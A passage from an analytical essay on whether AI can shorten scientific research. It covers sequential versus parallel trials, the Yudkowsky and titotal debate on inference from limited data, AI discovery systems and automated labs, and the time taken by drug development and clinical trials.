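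Some results had to wait, however large the budget. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor might contain an isotope that would set the bomb off too early. Scientists could not measure how much of the isotope it contained until DuPont had built a trial reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The reactor started up in November 1943 and supplied samples the following spring. Because of the measurements, Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944 and reorganised around implosion, a method that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Small teams had already been working on implosion, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing.

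Engineers made an equally important discovery only when they ran the first full-scale pile, at Hanford in Washington State. On 27 September 1944 its power began to fall after three hours, and by the next evening it had stopped. The cause was xenon, a by-product that absorbed the neutrons needed for the reaction. Nobody had foreseen the problem, but DuPont had installed many extra tubes for uranium, over the objections of some scientists, and filling them gave enough power to overcome the effect. Without the spare tubes, the project would have needed another round of design.

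The project also saved time by starting some stages before the ones they depended on had finished. Construction at Hanford was under way by the summer of 1943, before the trial pile in Tennessee had run. The risk was that the earlier result would invalidate the later work. This did not happen at Hanford, but it did with the plutonium gun, which engineers had already built and test-fired when measurements ruled it out. Vaccine developers later overlapped the phases of human trials, also to save time.

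One famous success is weak evidence about how well such methods work in general. The project had an extraordinary budget and workforce, and a physical theory that turned out to be essentially right. Scherer notes that there is no systematic evidence on how widely research projects use parallel paths.

### What the record of past discoveries would have to show

People may have taken research steps one at a time because they lacked money, staff or ideas, so the order of past discoveries does not show how much of research has to be sequential. Citations do not show this either, because a paper may cite earlier work that it did not need. A useful record would list the earlier results that researchers needed before they could design each important trial.

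Project histories come closest to measuring serial depth, the longest chain of trials that had to run in sequence. *The Role of Project Histories in the Study of R&D* (Marschak, 1964) presents several for military technology, with the main uncertainties at each stage, the developers' commitments, and the total effort. To measure serial depth, such a history would also need dated laboratory notes of the options considered and rejected, and the length of every trial. One could then add up the lengths of the trials in the longest necessary chain and compare the total with the length of the whole project. If a discovery took twenty years but its longest chain was five trials of a year each, unlimited parallel work could have saved at most fifteen years. Saving more time would have required faster trials or a way to do without one of them.

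For some projects, an experiment could supply part of the answer. OpenAI's robots could add each change from the final protein recipe separately to the original one. If a change lowered the cost as much on its own as in the final recipe, it would be separable, and the team could in principle have tested it in the first round. But this would not show that anyone could have thought of it then. The team may have got the idea from an earlier failure, so the notes would matter even where the experiment was easy to run.

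Failed trials are also the part of the record most likely to be missing. A history that includes only the steps leading to the final result will make the sequence of experiments look shorter than it was, because it leaves out the failures that researchers used to decide where to look next.

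## Whether prediction, simulation and automated laboratories reduce the trials needed

When each trial depends on the last, running more trials at once helps only a little. A project finishes much sooner only if it needs fewer rounds or each round takes less time. Better reasoning might reduce the number of rounds by helping researchers learn more from each result or by predicting some results reliably enough to make the trial unnecessary. Several AI systems now choose experiments, and some also run them with robots. Announcements about these systems often don't specify whether they needed fewer rounds, ran more trials in each round or finished each round sooner.

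### What an observation can settle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about superintelligent AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in the story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a better reasoner could learn far more from the same evidence. In the story's world, the average IQ is 140 and people as capable as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information a second, and after six weeks people have received about half a megabyte. Years of thought leave them with two main theories. When more data arrives a decade later, the first 128 bits fit one theory and contradict the other. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very poorly. He writes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

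He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so choosing among 1,024 equally likely hypotheses takes at least ten bits. But a single picture contains millions of bits, so people learn far less from data than this limit allows.

Reasoning can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a pump is working badly and any one of eight parts could be at fault. A technician who replaces one part at a time needs up to seven trials, and 4.4 on average. Another technician first works out how each fault would affect the pump's temperature, noise and pressure. If each reading is either normal or abnormal, there are eight possible patterns. If each fault produces a different pattern, a single run identifies the faulty part.

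But suppose two of the faults produce the same pattern. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the first is true) / P(observation if the second is true)

If the observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Thinking longer or repeating the run won't help, so the technician has to measure something else.

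A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Apples would also appear to fall if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground simply pulled on everything near it. An observer could look for two apples drawing together as direct evidence that masses attract one another, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance to measure the attraction between two objects. General relativity is even harder to confirm, because the evidence for it came from the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

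The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, and he grants that nothing can be learned about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. Considering the right theory early can still reduce the rounds of experiment needed, because researchers can work out which measurement would be decisive. A physicist who already suspected general relativity could go straight to photographing stars near the Sun, but would still have to wait for an eclipse.

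Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another, and notes that nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines. He thinks astronomy and high-energy physics are limited by their instruments. But most laboratories close at night, which he takes as a sign that researchers' thinking holds them back more than their equipment does. This inference is reasonable for work with microscopes and robots, which stand idle overnight, but weaker for experiments on cell cultures and ageing mice, which continue after the laboratory closes.

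He also acknowledges that better instruments take a long time to build, so a very fast thinker might still have to wait for them. But he argues that a superintelligence would start with vast amounts of existing data and today's laboratory services, and would draw every possible inference from them. In a footnote he mentions theoretical results showing that a learner who can choose its own questions may learn much faster than one who only observes. In the previous section's search among 1,024 doses, a researcher who chooses each dose finds the lowest effective one in ten tests, while one who sees results only for doses picked at random needs about 1,500 on average. So part of the benefit of intelligence comes from designing experiments, and an AI gets that part only if someone runs them.

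### Ranking candidates before testing them

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models research as a search through a huge number of possible designs, such as all the molecules that chemists could build from a set of parts. A theory, an expert's intuition or an AI system estimates each design's chance of success. The researcher tests the designs in order, starting with the most promising, and stops when one succeeds or when the next one's chance is too low to justify the cost of testing it. Better estimates put successful designs earlier in the order, so the search needs fewer tests.

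Suppose 10 out of 1,010 compounds work. If a laboratory tests them in random order, the average number of tests up to the first success is

(number of compounds + 1) / (number that work + 1) = 1,011 / 11 = 92

Now suppose a predictor sorts the compounds into a shortlist and a remainder, and the laboratory tests the shortlist first, in random order. The table shows what happens as the predictor becomes less accurate.

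| Predictor | Working compounds on shortlist | Duds on shortlist | Average tests to first success | Average rounds at 100 tests a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92 | 1.5 |
| Good | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Fair | 7 | 100 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Weak | 4 | 300 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Misleading | 0 | 100 | 183 | 2.4 |

The fair predictor finds almost as many of the working compounds as the good one, but the laboratory needs nearly seven times as many tests because it has to work through ten times as many duds. The extra testing grows with the size of the search. If the ten working compounds were among a million duds and the fair predictor still let through a tenth of the duds, the laboratory would need about 12,500 tests on average. With a misleading predictor, the laboratory needs more tests than with no predictor, because it tests the whole shortlist before it looks elsewhere.

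The more tests a laboratory can run at once, the less time a predictor saves. If the laboratory tests one compound at a time, the fair predictor reduces the search from 92 rounds to about 14. If it tests a hundred at a time, the search takes 1.5 rounds without a predictor, and a perfect one could save only half a round. Prediction therefore saves the most time where trials are too expensive to run in bulk, as with aircraft prototypes or studies of old animals. It mainly saves materials where robots can test thousands of mixtures in a day.

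Better prediction can also lead to more testing. If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $20,000, a compound is worth testing only if its chance of success is at least 2%. Without a predictor the chance is 1%, so nobody starts the search. Compounds on the fair predictor's shortlist have a 6.5% chance, which makes them worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues warn that society may not benefit from AI predictions without significant investment in the capacity to test them.

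They also find that faster tests favour working in sequence. With the fair predictor, a laboratory could test all 107 shortlisted compounds at once, or test them one by one and stop after 13.5 on average. At $1,000 a test, going one by one saves about $93,500 but adds the time of 12.5 tests. This is worthwhile only if a delay the length of one test costs less than about $7,500. Far more projects meet that condition when a test takes a day than when it takes a month. A laboratory with faster tests may therefore choose to run more rounds and still finish sooner.

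In the basic model, a failed test does not change the ranking of the remaining candidates. In an extension, researchers can choose a less promising test because its result would improve later predictions. Most of the systems below resemble the extension in that they revise their predictions after each round.

### AlphaFold and GNoME

In a 2020 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. Laboratories had measured these shapes but not yet published them, and many of the predictions came close to the accuracy of the measurements. Measuring one shape can take months, so for many proteins AlphaFold removes a step from a project. The later steps remain, because researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

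Protein folding was Yudkowsky's main example of how thinking might get around slow instruments. In 2013 he wrote that if reasoning alone could solve it, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. That nanotechnology has not followed AlphaFold is only weak evidence against him, since AlphaFold is a specialised tool and no superintelligence was there to exploit it. AlphaFold also did not meet his condition, because it learned from a public archive of protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, rather than by reasoning alone. The trials it saves today therefore depend on a very large number of earlier ones. Many slow experiments, such as trials of treatments for ageing, have no comparable archive.

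Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in 2023, similarly predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. The laboratories chose those materials for their own reasons, so their successes do not show what share of the other predictions are correct. Even when a material is stable, someone still has to find a way to make it and then measure whether it is useful.

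The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to make new materials and an AI system to interpret the results and propose the next experiments. Its researchers reported in a 2023 *Nature* paper that it had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, they later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned the claim. Misinterpreting a result matters especially here because the AI uses each result to plan later experiments.

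### Co-Scientist and Robin

The two AI systems that Blekhman discussed, Co-Scientist and Robin, propose experiments that people then carry out. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, much as chess players are ranked. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against the literature and data. In the search model, Co-Scientist is a predictor that ranks ideas before anyone tests them.

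Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* reports that some drugs Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells selectively in the laboratory. Some of its suggested targets for treating liver scarring also worked in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown from cells. These results don't show how many trials Co-Scientist saved, because that depends on how many candidates experts would have had to test without it.

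Co-Scientist's third success is better evidence that reasoning can replace a round of experiments. It proposed a mechanism of gene exchange between bacteria that researchers at Imperial College had found in the laboratory but not yet published. A team that started with this hypothesis could have skipped some of its early exploration, but it would still have needed an experiment to confirm the hypothesis. One case also does not show how often similar proposals are wrong. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose making this comparison more systematically, by giving an AI system only the data available before a famous breakthrough and seeing whether it arrives at the same idea.

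Robin comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible causes of the disease, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers it suggested 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested five of its top suggestions on cells, and one, Y-27632, improved the clearing of debris. (FutureHouse's announcement gives the number as ten.)

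Two further experiments drew on that result. One measured gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632 and found a threefold increase in the activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. The other tested ten more drugs, of which the best was ripasudil. It works in the same way as Y-27632, and doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma. Finding ripasudil therefore took two trials in sequence, since it did not depend on the gene experiment.

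One trial might have been enough. A larger first round could have covered all 30 suggestions, or several drugs of the same type as Y-27632, but Robin proposed ripasudil only after seeing the first results. Robin's clearest contribution was shortening the rounds. In each test, the cells spent an hour with the drug and three hours with beads that stood in for debris, so the two drug tests required only about eight hours of waiting for cells. The rest of a round is mostly reading, planning, laboratory work and analysis. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole project took two and a half months, including building Robin and writing the paper.

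Robin was fast, but its analysis was less reliable. It found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses showed that the drug had an effect, but a team choosing doses for the next round would make very different plans depending on which figure it used.

Robin also offers some support for Yudkowsky's view that people fail to draw conclusions already available in their data. It found the lead for Y-27632 in a single paper, which showed that the drug helped eye cells from human donors. Ghareeb and colleagues give other examples of connections that were made late. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts by 2010, but researchers discovered that it can protect hearing only ten years later, when they screened many drugs without a particular theory. For ketamine, the new use came 22 years after the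 main insight. Such examples are persuasive in hindsight, but they leave out the many connections that looked just as plausible and failed. The more of those failures there are, the longer a shortlist has to be. A predictor would need negative and unpublished results to learn from them, and Clinical Laboratory International reports that the papers on both systems call for better access to such results.

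In the version published in *Nature* in May 2026, Robin's researchers extended the tests to human eye cells grown from stem cells, and Robin proposed another drug, KL001, which has never been given to people. Nature Asia notes that the treatments Robin proposed would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Laboratories run by AI and robots

Automated laboratories are older than today's AI models. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a paper on the pitfalls of AI scientists, describes an early "Robot Scientist" that identified functional genes in yeast by itself. Newer laboratories run more kinds of experiment and use AI models that can draw on published knowledge. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, point out that such a laboratory can be slow because its AI chooses too many experiments of little value, or because every round needs an expensive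 measurement. One part of their design uses past results and knowledge of the field to choose more informative experiments. Another predicts the expensive measurement so the laboratory doesn't have to make it every round.

The most impressive gains in speed come from fields where measurements are quick. Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had found a way to steer light of the kind LEDs give off, and expected to spend years refining it. Sandia's *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* reports that an automated laboratory improved their best result fourfold in about five hours. The AI ran its tests on real optical equipment rather than in simulation. Each measurement took so little time that nearly all of the expected years must have been for human work between measurements. In chemistry, Human Progress' *Self driving labs are the new AI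 asset* repeats a news report that an automated catalyst laboratory produced more knowledge in five days than researchers usually do in six months.

The benefit of running many trials is clearer in biology. *LUMI lab* (2026), a summary of a paper in *Cell*, describes a laboratory that searches for lipids, fatty molecules that can carry genetic material into cells. Its AI model was trained on molecules in general before the search began. After each batch, the model chose new lipids partly to find good ones and partly to fill gaps in its data. The robots made and screened more than 1,700, and the best one delivered gene-editing machinery well enough to edit 20.3% of the targeted lung cells in mice. The AI also identified that lipids with bromine in their tails worked unusually well, which could save later projects some trials. But 1,700 is a large number of physical tests, so the laboratory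 succeeded at least as much by running many trials quickly as by needing fewer of them.

OpenAI's protein project and the enzyme laboratory described earlier show a similar mixture. The protein project took six rounds and the enzyme laboratory took three, with far more tests per round than a person could easily run by hand. Neither had a comparison group in which experts worked with the same robots, so it is impossible to separate what the AI's judgement added from what the robots added.

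*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2026) reviews attempts to measure how much the AI contributes. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same target, often with random choice as the reference. The enhancement factor compares the results they achieve with the same number of experiments. In the compound search above, the fair predictor has an acceleration factor of 6.8 compared with random choice. Few chemists choose at random, however, and if an expert's intuition is as good as the weak predictor, the factor compared with that expert is 4.5.

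The acceleration factor also counts experiments but not rounds, so it can make a slower method look better. In the dose search, testing one dose per round scores better than testing three because it takes ten tests instead of 15, but it takes twice as long. A laboratory that wants to finish sooner should report the number of experiments, the number of rounds and how long each round took.

It is also unclear how widely these results apply. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, write that narrow scope, equipment that doesn't work well together and dependence on human-written rules have limited the impact of early automated laboratories. Researchers have started with problems that robots can handle and that give quick answers. Saving a round of experiments would matter most for problems that take years to give an answer,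 but robots have the least effect on those.

### When the simulation itself needs slow trials

Kelly objected that researchers must check a simulation against the slow trials it is meant to replace. The time a simulation can save depends on how often they must check it.

Suppose a company builds a simulator that predicts whether a treatment will lengthen the lives of mice, and a real trial takes three years. The company tests the simulator by comparing its predictions with real trials of randomly chosen treatments. If all n predictions are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore needs about 60 correct predictions to show that the error rate is below 5%, and about 300 for 1%. All 300 trials can run at once, so the check is expensive but takes only three years. If the simulator passes, it could replace many later rounds of trials, which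 is the kind of workaround Amodei expects.

The saving is much smaller if the simulator fails the test. The programmers can use the 300 results to correct it, but then those results can't fairly test the new version. They could hold some back for testing, but each test would then rest on fewer trials. If every version needs new trials and the fourth is the first to pass, checking takes twelve years. The company has many fewer treatments to test on mice, but it still has to wait for four rounds of trials in sequence.

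New kinds of treatment raise the same difficulty. A simulator that is accurate for drugs acting on one process in the body may be wrong about drugs acting on another, and a successful research programme will keep moving to treatments unlike those it started with. Each move may require another three-year check. The number of slow rounds then depends less on how many treatments the company tries than on how often it goes beyond what the simulator has been tested on.

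Old records can sometimes provide a quicker check. The company could give the simulator only data from before 2010, use it to predict the results of trials that began later, and compare the predictions with what happened. This works only if enough suitable trials exist and their results were not in the simulator's training data, which is hard to guarantee for an AI model trained on most published papers.

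To show that simulation had replaced a kind of trial, developers would have to publish predictions before the trials began, including predictions for treatments unlike those used to build the simulator. The trials would have to include treatments that the simulator predicted would fail, since otherwise nobody would discover the successes it had missed. The simulator could make some errors, because real trials also disagree with one another. If two trials of the same treatment agree nine times out of ten, a simulator that agrees with a trial equally often is about as informative as a second trial. The simulator would also have to stay that accurate over several generations of new treatments without further correction. AlphaFold passed a blind test of this kind for the shapes of proteins, which had already been measured. None of the laboratories or AI systems above has passed such a test for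 an effect that takes years to appear.

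## How long trials take in medicine and engineering, and what can shorten them

A trial can take from a few hours to several decades, depending on what it measures. In medicine, researchers must wait for cells to grow, drugs to act and diseases to progress. They must also find patients, prepare studies and get permission, and in a typical drug programme these tasks probably take longer than the waiting.

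### From cells to patients

The bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while human cells divide about once a day (McCarty, *Levers for Biological Progress*, 2024). Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, or about ten hours with *E. coli* and a month with human cells. Copying a gene and putting it into living cells, which molecular biologists do for nearly every experiment, takes up to a week because each step lasts from a few hours to a day.

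Some of these delays could shrink. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes and would produce the billion cells in under five hours. McCarty estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast as *E. coli*, or a way to copy genes without living cells, would save a day or two per experiment. But a faster organism doesn't help researchers who need to know how human cells behave. Other delays at the bench have nothing to do with growth, as when one London laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its reactions.

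Animal studies take longer. Companies usually give a drug to animals for two to four weeks before the first human trial. Drugs for long-term use also go through studies of six to nine months, and often a two-year cancer study in rats. The long studies usually run alongside human trials, so they seldom delay a project by their full length.

Human trials of a drug come in three phases. Phase I tests safety and doses in a small group, Phase II checks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. The table gives average lengths from two reviews, with the older figures from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* and those for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

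| Stage | Older estimate | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | – |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | – |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review (older figure runs to launch) | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |

The newer figures add up to the 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, so they must include the gaps between trials. A Phase II of 3.6 years therefore does not mean that anyone took the drug for 3.6 years.

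### Where the clinical years go

Clinical development took 9.3 years in 2024, including 17 months of gaps between trials, according to *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and collects data on them. Enrolling patients took an average of 15.9 months. The median American regulatory review time for 2012 to 2022 was 9.9 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. If each of three trials in a row took the average time to enrol, and the review took the median time, the 9.3 years divide roughly as follows.

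| Part of the programme | Months |
|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 48 |
| Gaps between trials | 17 |
| Regulatory review | 10 |
| Everything else, including setting up trials, treating and observing the last patients, and analysis | 37 |
| Total | 112 |

The estimate for recruitment is probably too high, because Phase I trials need few people. Early patients also take the drug while later ones are still being recruited, so those 48 months include some treatment and observation. But the wait for patients' bodies to respond after the last one joins accounts for at most about a third of the total.

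The totals are uncertain by several months. According to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, IQVIA's next report revised the 2024 figures to 8.9 years of development and 14.9 months of enrolment. The report found that both rose in 2025, to 10 years and 16.3 months. Gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

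Smith, Hart and colleagues, in *Accelerating Drug Development* (2026), another IQVIA publication, found a shorter time using a different measure. They followed each drug approved between 2020 and 2024 from its first trial to its first approval anywhere in the world, which took a median of about eight years. They also report that the drug company Eli Lilly cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5 by reorganising, preparing for decisions before results arrived, and recruiting patients faster. That is a large reduction for changes that did not make any disease progress faster, though it is the company's own example and has no comparison group.

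### One drug without thinking or paperwork

Suppose a company develops a drug for a chronic disease and each stage takes the average time, based on the newer figures where they exist. The company would need 16 years to choose a target, find a drug and win approval. Now suppose that AI systems do all the thinking instantly, and that ethics boards, contract offices and regulators respond immediately.

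The physical work determines how much time remains. In this illustration, discovery takes ten two-week rounds of making and testing compounds. Making a first batch and testing it on animals takes three months. Phase I takes three months, because doctors raise the dose in steps and watch for side effects after each one. Patients take the drug for six months in Phase II and for a year in Phase III. Recruitment takes 3 months for Phase I, 9 for Phase II and 16 for Phase III.

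| Stage | Today (months) | No thinking or administration (months) | Patients also available at once (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety tests | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Phase I | 28 | 6 | 3 |
| Phase II | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Phase III | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Review | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 years | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |

If thinking and administration took no time, the programme would run 3.4 times as fast. If patients were also available immediately, it would run 6.6 times as fast, and the remaining time would be spent on chemistry, animals and patients.

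The 2.4-year figure depends heavily on the disease. Phase III trials for osteoporosis follow people for three to five years, so the same programme would take 4.4 to 6.4 years. A programme for a cancer drug that shrinks tumours within three months and wins approval after Phase II would take 14 months.

Most drugs also fail. Those that entered Phase I between 2011 and 2020 had only a 7.9% chance of approval, according to the trade association BIO. A company that tried one drug after another would go through the early stages many times. If it instead started 28 at once, and their chances were independent, it would have a 90% chance that at least one would succeed. At a 50% success rate, four would be enough. Better drug design therefore mostly saves money for a company that can afford to test many drugs at once, but saves many years for one that has to test them in sequence.

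A higher success rate does not shorten any single trial. Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), and her best evidence is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict so well which drugs will work that about 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

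### Early markers in place of final outcomes

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring an early marker, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of the slower outcome that patients care about. For example, they can measure tumour size instead of how long patients live, or bone density instead of fractures. In the United States, a drug for a serious disease can receive "accelerated approval" if it improves a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials.

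The lung cancer drug sotorasib is an extreme example of fast development. Amgen started Phase I in 2018 and extended the trial directly to a larger group of patients when the drug looked promising. Tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, and the drug won approval in May 2021, about 2.8 years after the first dose. Smith, Hart and colleagues credit the marker, but also a well-understood target and early agreement with the regulator.

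The average time such markers save is hard to estimate. Among drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2022, those with accelerated approval had a median development time of 4.9 years, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no expedited programme, according to *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*. But drugs with dramatic effects are more likely to qualify, and smaller trials can show that they work, so the marker may not explain the whole difference. A study of drugs for rare diseases, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, compared drugs with and without accelerated approval that were all in other expedited programmes. The median was 7.2 years for both groups.

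The main risk is that a treatment improves the marker without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. But in a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

To establish a marker, researchers need many trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome. It took 12 years to qualify bone density as a marker for osteoporosis trials. The trials had already happened, so Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak incentives and a slow regulatory process. AI could help with the analysis, but somebody would still have to persuade companies to share their records.

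Besides saving time, short-term markers attract private research spending. Blood cancers, where the FDA accepts such markers for about 92% of approvals, drew 112% more of this spending than solid tumours, where it accepts them for about half. Better drug design may therefore go mostly to diseases whose outcomes can be measured quickly, unless the slower outcomes can be measured faster too.

### Larger trials and earlier looks at the data

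When a trial is waiting for rare events, more participants can shorten it. Suppose 1% of untreated people break a bone each year and a new drug reduces the rate by 30%. With two equal groups, a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the number of fractures the trial must record is approximately

4 · (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln 0.7)² = 330

On average, 0.85% of participants have a fracture each year. A trial with 10,000 people therefore takes 3.9 years to reach 330 fractures, which is close to how long real osteoporosis trials take. With 40,000 people it takes about a year, and with 160,000 about three months.

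So part of what looks like a biological delay comes from the size of the trial. But a three-month trial would not work, because the drug takes time to strengthen bone and would prevent few fractures that early. It would also miss side effects that appear only after years. Existing osteoporosis trials cost roughly $50,000 or more per participant, so a trial with 40,000 people would cost $2 billion at that price, although a shorter trial would save on follow-up. Recruiting that many people would also take longer unless the company opened many more clinics.

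An adaptive trial changes as it runs, according to rules set beforehand. It may drop a dose that isn't working, send more patients to a better treatment, or stop as soon as the answer is clear. Sotorasib's trial expanded when the early results were good, so the next phase didn't need a separate start.

Checking the data repeatedly during a trial raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test an ineffective drug five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. They must therefore require stronger evidence at each check, which makes the trial somewhat larger if it runs to the end. Adapting a trial also requires results to arrive while researchers can still change it. If a trial recruits all its patients within 16 months but measures their outcomes two years after they join, recruitment will end before the first result arrives.

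The FDA is also trying to shorten the gaps between trials. In April 2026 it announced two cancer trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, in which it receives safety signals and results as they arrive (FDA 2026). The agency hopes this will eventually remove the pause between phases. At best, that would save the 17 to 20 months a programme now spends between trials, but it would not shorten the observation times.

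### Overlapping phases and the COVID-19 vaccines

Drug companies can also overlap stages, as the Manhattan Project did. Eli Lilly did this with the diabetes drug tirzepatide. The cost depends on how often the earlier trial fails. Suppose one drug in three passes Phase II, and starting Phase III a year early means spending $50 million before the Phase II result is known. For each drug that passes, two fail, so the company wastes an average of $100 million for each year it saves on a successful drug. Patients in the later trial also take a drug that doctors know less about.

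The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of overlap. Moderna's vaccine followed this timetable in 2020:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose in Phase I |
| 29 May | Phase II begins |
| 27 July | Phase III begins |
| 16 November | Moderna announces its first results on effectiveness |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use |

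Phase II began before Phase I had finished, and Phase III began only two months after Phase II. The United States government also paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. This risked producing doses that would have to be thrown away, but it let the companies ship doses within days of authorisation.

Little of Phase III could have gone faster without accepting less evidence. Participants received their two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. Money and urgency had removed other delays, so this wait, though only three months, took up most of the trial, which ran for less than five months from the first injection to authorisation.

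Covid-19 vaccines were developed in unusually favourable circumstances. Scientists already knew which viral protein to target from years of work on related coronaviruses, and they had also spent years working on messenger RNA vaccines. Healthy volunteers were easy to find, and symptoms appear within days of infection. The virus was spreading so fast that 196 of the 30,000 participants in Moderna's trial had fallen ill by the final analysis in November 2020, 185 of them in the placebo group. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long to collect that many cases.

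Emergency authorisation also came before full approval, which Moderna's vaccine did not receive until January 2022. For these reasons, Smith, Hart and colleagues leave COVID-19 out of their statistics. The vaccines are strong evidence that gaps and paperwork can shrink, but they provide little evidence about trials for diseases that take ten years to develop. A trial of an Alzheimer's vaccine could have the same budget and overlapping phases and still spend many years waiting for cases.

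### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The clearest reports of AI saving time concern the stages before human trials. Life Science Leader's trade article *AI, POS, and ROI* reports that Exscientia took 12 months to discover a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that many AI-assisted programmes finish discovery in under four years, compared with five or more for conventional ones. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Innovations in Clinical Trials* (2025), Insilico Medicine found a new target for a lung-scarring disease and designed a lead compound against it in 18 months, and the drug had reached Phase II by 2024. These accounts come from trade and vendor publications and concentrate on successes, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

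Reducing drug discovery from 4.5 years to 18 months shortens a 16-year programme by only 19%. The effect would be larger if AI also found drugs that were more likely to pass their trials.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-assisted drugs from small biotechnology companies passed Phase I trials 75% of the time, well above the rate for similar drugs developed without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI-assisted drugs had gone through Phase III to compare. The number of programmes was small, and companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

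The pattern fits how these companies use AI. Most use it to design molecules for targets that biologists already know, and fewer use it to find new targets. Better molecules could easily be safer, and Phase I mainly tests safety. Phase II mainly tests whether the drug works, which depends more on whether the target matters in the disease. Matching other drugs' results in Phase II is still good news, because it means that AI-assisted drugs that pass Phase I don't then fail more often than others.

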